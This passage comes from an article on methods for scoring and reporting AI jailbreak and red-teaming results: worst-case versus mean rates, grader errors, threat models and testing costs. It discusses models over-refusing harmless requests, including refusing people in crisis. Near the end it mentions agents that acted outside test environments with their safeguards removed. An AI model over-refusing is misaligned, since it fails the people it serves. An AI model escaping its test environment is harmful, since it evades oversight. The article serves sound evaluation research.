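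| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0 | 43.5 | 27.7 | 33.7 | 43.5 | 19.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1 | 73.4 | 28.5 | 45.7 | 73.4 | 55.3 |
| Nova Micro | 64.9 | 30.9 | 58.5 | 47.9 | 64.9 | 34.1 |

Gemini 3 Pro has a lower mean than Nova Micro, so it looks slightly safer on average. But its worse rate is more than eight points higher than Nova Micro's, so it looks less safe if you expect attackers to find its weak spot. Pooling makes Gemini look about twice as safe as Nova Micro, and safer than Nova 2 Lite, which looks much safer than Gemini under the other rules.

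An evaluator could also compromise between the mean and the worse rate. With two rates, the worse one equals the mean plus half the gap, so a score that gives the worse rate a weight of $\lambda$ and the mean a weight of $1-\lambda$ is

$$S_\lambda=\text{mean}+\lambda\times\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{gap}.$$

If $\lambda$ is the weight given to the worse rate, the weighted score is $45.7+27.6\lambda$ for Gemini and $47.9+17.0\lambda$ for Nova Micro. Nova Micro moves ahead once $\lambda$ is just over a fifth.

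Neither ranking is very reliable. The 2.2-point difference between the means could be due to chance. The 8.4-point difference between the worse rates is larger than chance would normally produce if Cisco's attacks were independent, but not if attacks in the same conversation tended to succeed or fail together.

Each rule also measures something different. The mean is the expected success rate when half of all attacks are conversational, and the worse rate is the success rate for an attacker who knows which approach works better. The pooled figure applies only to Cisco's mixture of attacks, which Cisco didn't choose to match real use. Because the two tests used different requests, even the mean doesn't clearly estimate anything beyond the results of those two tests.

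Many comparisons don't depend on the rule for combining the two rates. The four models in the table, together with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4, Nova Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off, form 28 pairs. In 17 of them, one model has the lower rate in both tests, so the pooled figure, the mean and the worse rate all rank it first. An evaluator could report those 17 orderings without a formula and say that the other 11 depend on the attacker.

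### Worst cases across many categories

With more than two rates, an evaluator can average the worst few instead of looking only at the very worst. If $r_{(1)}$ is a model's highest attack success rate, $r_{(2)}$ the next highest and so on, the worst-$k$ average is

$$W_k=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}r_{(i)}.$$

Setting $k$ to 1 gives the worst case, and setting it to the number of categories gives the ordinary mean.

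*Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models, most of which write out their reasoning before they answer. The table uses the paper's attack success rates for four models in four of its ten safety categories. The last three columns are worst-$k$ averages over those four categories.

| Model | Economic crime | Violence | Copyright | Self-harm | All four | Worst two | Worst one |
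|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 29.7 | 32.4 | 31.4 | 29.4 | 30.8 | 31.9 | 32.4 |
| DPSK-Qwen-14B | 59.5 | 64.9 | 97.1 | 58.8 | 70.1 | 81.0 | 97.1 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 70.3 | 67.6 | 71.4 | 73.5 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 73.5 |
| DeepMath-Zero | 78.4 | 59.5 | 94.3 | 52.9 | 71.3 | 86.3 | 94.3 |

The bottom three models have almost the same ordinary average. The worst-two average separates GLM, which is about equally weak in every category, from the other two, which fail almost every time on copyright. The choice of $k$ also matters, because DPSK-Qwen does better than DeepMath on the worst two categories but worse on the single worst. The difference on the single worst category is only one request, since the percentages fit categories of 34 to 37 requests.

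Small categories also make worst cases look worse than they are. Suppose a model's true rate is 30% in each of ten categories, and a tester sends 35 requests per category. By chance alone, the highest of the ten observed rates will be about 42% on average. With more categories it would be higher still, even if the model stayed the same. Evaluators who report worst cases therefore need larger samples than those who report means, or a second sample to confirm the result for the worst category.

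A worst-case rule also treats every category as equally serious. DPSK-Qwen's worst category is copyright, but a company running a service for teenagers would care more about self-harm, where DPSK-Qwen did better than GLM. Yu and colleagues recommend grading failures by severity and combining failure rates with estimates of how often each kind of request occurs. If two products both fail on 5% of harmful requests, but one receives ten times as many such requests per user, its users encounter ten times as many failures. Few benchmarks support this kind of calculation. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish levels of severity, and Yu and colleagues found a principled justification for the levels in 14 of those.

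### A mean and a spread

CreditAudit reports a model's mean score across harmless changes to the system prompt and the standard deviation, $\sigma$, of those scores. It also converts $\sigma$ into a grade. The steadiest quarter of the tested models get AAA, the next two quarters get AA and A, and the least steady quarter get BBB. For agents and other uses in which failures have serious consequences, Song and colleagues advise buyers to consider only models with a good grade, then choose the one with the highest mean.

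The pair of numbers is more informative than a mean alone, but the grade can mislead. It depends on which other models were tested, so a model can drop from AAA to AA because a steadier one is added. About a quarter of the models must get BBB even if all are very steady. The grade also doesn't depend on the level of the score, so a model would have a $\sigma$ of zero and get AAA if it answered every question wrongly under every prompt or, in a safety test, gave in to every attack.

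Screening by grade first can also rule out the better model. Qwen3 32B got AAA with a mean of 59.1 and a $\sigma$ of 1.3, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite got BBB with a mean of 67.3 and a $\sigma$ of 2.6. Even two standard deviations below its mean, Flash-Lite would score slightly higher than Qwen would two standard deviations above its own. A buyer who followed the rule would give up about eight points to avoid variation that would rarely, if ever, put Flash-Lite behind. Song and colleagues' caution makes more sense for work that resembles MMLU-Pro, where Flash-Lite's score varied much more.

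A standard deviation suits changes that nobody makes in order to break the model, such as a product team's edits to its system prompt. Attackers can choose the conditions that work best for them, so the model's worst result across protocols is more informative than the spread when evaluating attacks.

### Whole conversations and unnecessary refusals

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, gives advice on designing, running and reporting safety tests. It acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests that somebody built. Much of the advice concerns what a test should count as a failure.

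To test conversations, Anthropic has one model play the user and respond to what the tested model writes. According to Business Standard, the tested model fails the whole conversation if it gives an inappropriate response at any point. This worst-case rule makes the failure rate depend on the length of the conversation, so a published rate needs to include the number of turns. For example, a model with an independent 2% chance of failing at each turn would fail about 18% of ten-turn conversations and 33% of twenty-turn ones.

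A simulated user that reacts to the model is more realistic than a fixed script, but two models then never have quite the same conversation. Some of the difference between their scores will come from chance differences between those conversations, which only repeated runs can average out. In separate guidance, Anthropic asks researchers to be explicit about how simulated users may differ from real ones and to check them against real usage where possible.

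Anthropic also argues against scoring models by refusals alone. A model that refused every question about suicide would score well on such a test but fail the people who most needed an answer. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic counts refusing to talk to someone in crisis as a failure. The company recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. Publishing both rates would show when a stricter model gets a higher composite score by refusing more requests of every kind.

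### Grader errors for each model

Anthropic advises checking automated graders against human experts. Business Standard reports that such graders can miss harmful information because a response also contains a warning, and they may favour longer responses or models from their own developer. In separate guidance, Anthropic asks researchers to publish how often graders agree with experts, to consider grading with a different model from the one being tested, and to read a sample of the transcripts themselves.

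A single agreement rate is not enough for comparing models, as the invented systems P and Q showed. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the grader's errors separately for each model and each jailbreak, which would have revealed the problem.

Following their recommendation takes a lot of human reading, especially for the safest models. If a grader catches about 80% of real successes, a tester needs about 250 of them to estimate that share to within 5 percentage points. If a model fails 2% of the time, people would have to read about 12,000 of its responses to find that many. The tester can't read only the responses that the grader flagged, because the purpose is to find the successes it missed. FAR.AI ran into this problem with Claude and GPT models, whose checked responses contained no real successes.

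### A stated threat model

All these figures are easier to interpret if the tester first writes down what each one is supposed to estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues ask testers to state what counts as success, the population of goals and the conditions the attacker works under. The three priorities in Anthropic's advice are defining the target before testing, validating graders and reporting uncertainty.

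Evaluators could state this in a short paragraph above the results. For a test of conversations, they might write that the attacker wants help with fraud, uses the public chatbot with its usual filters, can send ten messages per conversation and start five conversations, and succeeds if an expert would judge any response to be usable help. A reader could then see that a success rate for the model without those filters, with one message per goal, measures something different. Anthropic's guidance similarly warns researchers not to test through a developer's interface if they want to measure risk in a consumer chatbot.

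A stated target also limits what people can claim afterwards. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) suggests asking of any AI safety test what it measured and what claims that supports. Batalis's example is a model that can spot errors that testers added to published laboratory protocols. This is not direct evidence that the model could help someone fix a failed experiment, although the two skills may overlap.

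### What rules and official testers disclose

Official frameworks leave most of these choices to the tester. Conley and Chang looked at the AI Risk Management Framework and related guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, and at the European Union's AI Act, whose Article 15 requires robustness and cybersecurity testing for high-risk systems. They report that, as of May 2026, none of these specified whether to test with single messages or conversations, whether to report results separately for each attack strategy, or how to label small samples. Two companies could therefore follow the frameworks and still publish rates that can't be compared.

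Some official testers have disclosed a good deal without a rule requiring it. In their report on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the American and British AI safety institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) printed the instructions for the automated grader in the American safeguard tests, described how they had developed the grader, and gave the distribution of the number of messages before each submission. Another laboratory can use the grader's instructions to mark its own responses in the same way or to check whether a different grader changes the result.

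Outside testing is likely to grow. In September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed voluntary commitments that included working with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that these evaluators have no uniform set of rules and less power than the companies they assess. Without agreed rules on disclosure, a company could probably negotiate which results are published.

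### The case for a single number

People who use safety tests often have to make a decision, such as whether to release a model or which of several products to buy. If the evaluator doesn't turn the results into a choice, a reader who knows less about the test will have to.

A yes-or-no decision doesn't need an average, though. A developer could require every rate to stay below a limit, which is the same as applying the limit to the worst rate. If the limit were 25% in both of Cisco's tests, only Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 would pass among the eight models compared above. If the same limit applied to the mean, Nova 2 Lite would pass too, despite failing on a third of single messages.

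Companies can quote long tables selectively, a serious drawback that single numbers avoid. Suppose five equally safe models take a test with 20 separate results, and chance decides which model comes first on each. Each model then has a 99% chance of coming first at least once, so nearly every developer can advertise a first place. Choosing a headline score before the test prevents this, provided everyone keeps quoting it.

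Setting a pass mark in advance also makes a bad result harder to dismiss. A developer with 20 rates can say afterwards that the worst one came from an unrealistic attack, and may be right. If the developer had agreed beforehand that this attack counted, the objection could change only the next version of the test.

The agreement has to cover how uncertainty is calculated as well as the limit. Suppose a developer promised to release a model only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its multi-turn attack success rate was below 15%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 11.16% in Cisco's test. It would pass if the attacks were independent, since the upper end would be about 14.0%, but it would fail with an upper end of about 17.4% if the attacks within each conversation all succeeded or failed together.

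There is also some evidence that a test can rank models usefully even when it gives the wrong rate of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which certain models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, so the test overstated how often they would misbehave. Models that scored better in the test still tended to do better in real use. The study covered one kind of behaviour and involved no attacker, and OpenAI itself combines fixed tests with monitoring of real use and with AI agents that search for new failures.

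A single number seems defensible when it estimates one quantity that matters to a particular decision. A company that updates a customer-service agent every month could run the same test on the whole product each time and track one rate, weighted using its own logs of attempted attacks. A single score is harder to justify on a public leaderboard, because readers face different attackers and use different software. The leaderboard can still have a headline score if it also publishes the separate rates and shows which rankings would change under another reasonable rule for combining them.

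If a single score decides releases, developers also have a reason to optimise for it, and Goodhart's law can then apply in the strict sense. Evaluators could check whether improvements carry over by leaving some attacks and protocols out of the published score and occasionally testing models on them.

### What fuller testing costs

Testers can easily publish the results they already have, but getting enough results to report each rate separately takes much more work. To estimate a rate of about 20% to within 3 percentage points, a tester needs roughly 680 independent attacks. Testing five strategies, with reasoning on and off and with safeguards on and off, takes 20 combinations and more than 13,000 attacks on each model. At ten turns per attack, the model has to write over 130,000 responses, which then have to be graded. For comparison, Cisco ran about 466 multi-turn attacks per model.

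More realistic tests are also noisier. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that moving from a model to a whole system, and then to several agents, adds sources of variation in the final result. Testing a team of agents may therefore take more runs than testing a single model to reach the same precision, and each run costs more.

Evaluators can save money by testing in stages. FAR.AI tried each attack on eight requests before spending more on it. Similarly, evaluators could run a small test of both kinds and use Conley and Chang's 15-point rule to decide which models need a large one. Small tests can miss rare weaknesses, so this approach suits common failures better than rare and catastrophic ones.

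Some tests are dangerous to run as well as expensive. Measuring a model's own behaviour can mean switching off its usual safeguards, and a capable agent may then act outside the test environment. Ryan reports that after incidents of its own, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access and added real-time monitoring to the web-search tests that still need a connection. The company therefore has fewer results, at least for a while, for agents that browse the open web, where prompt injections are a particular concern.
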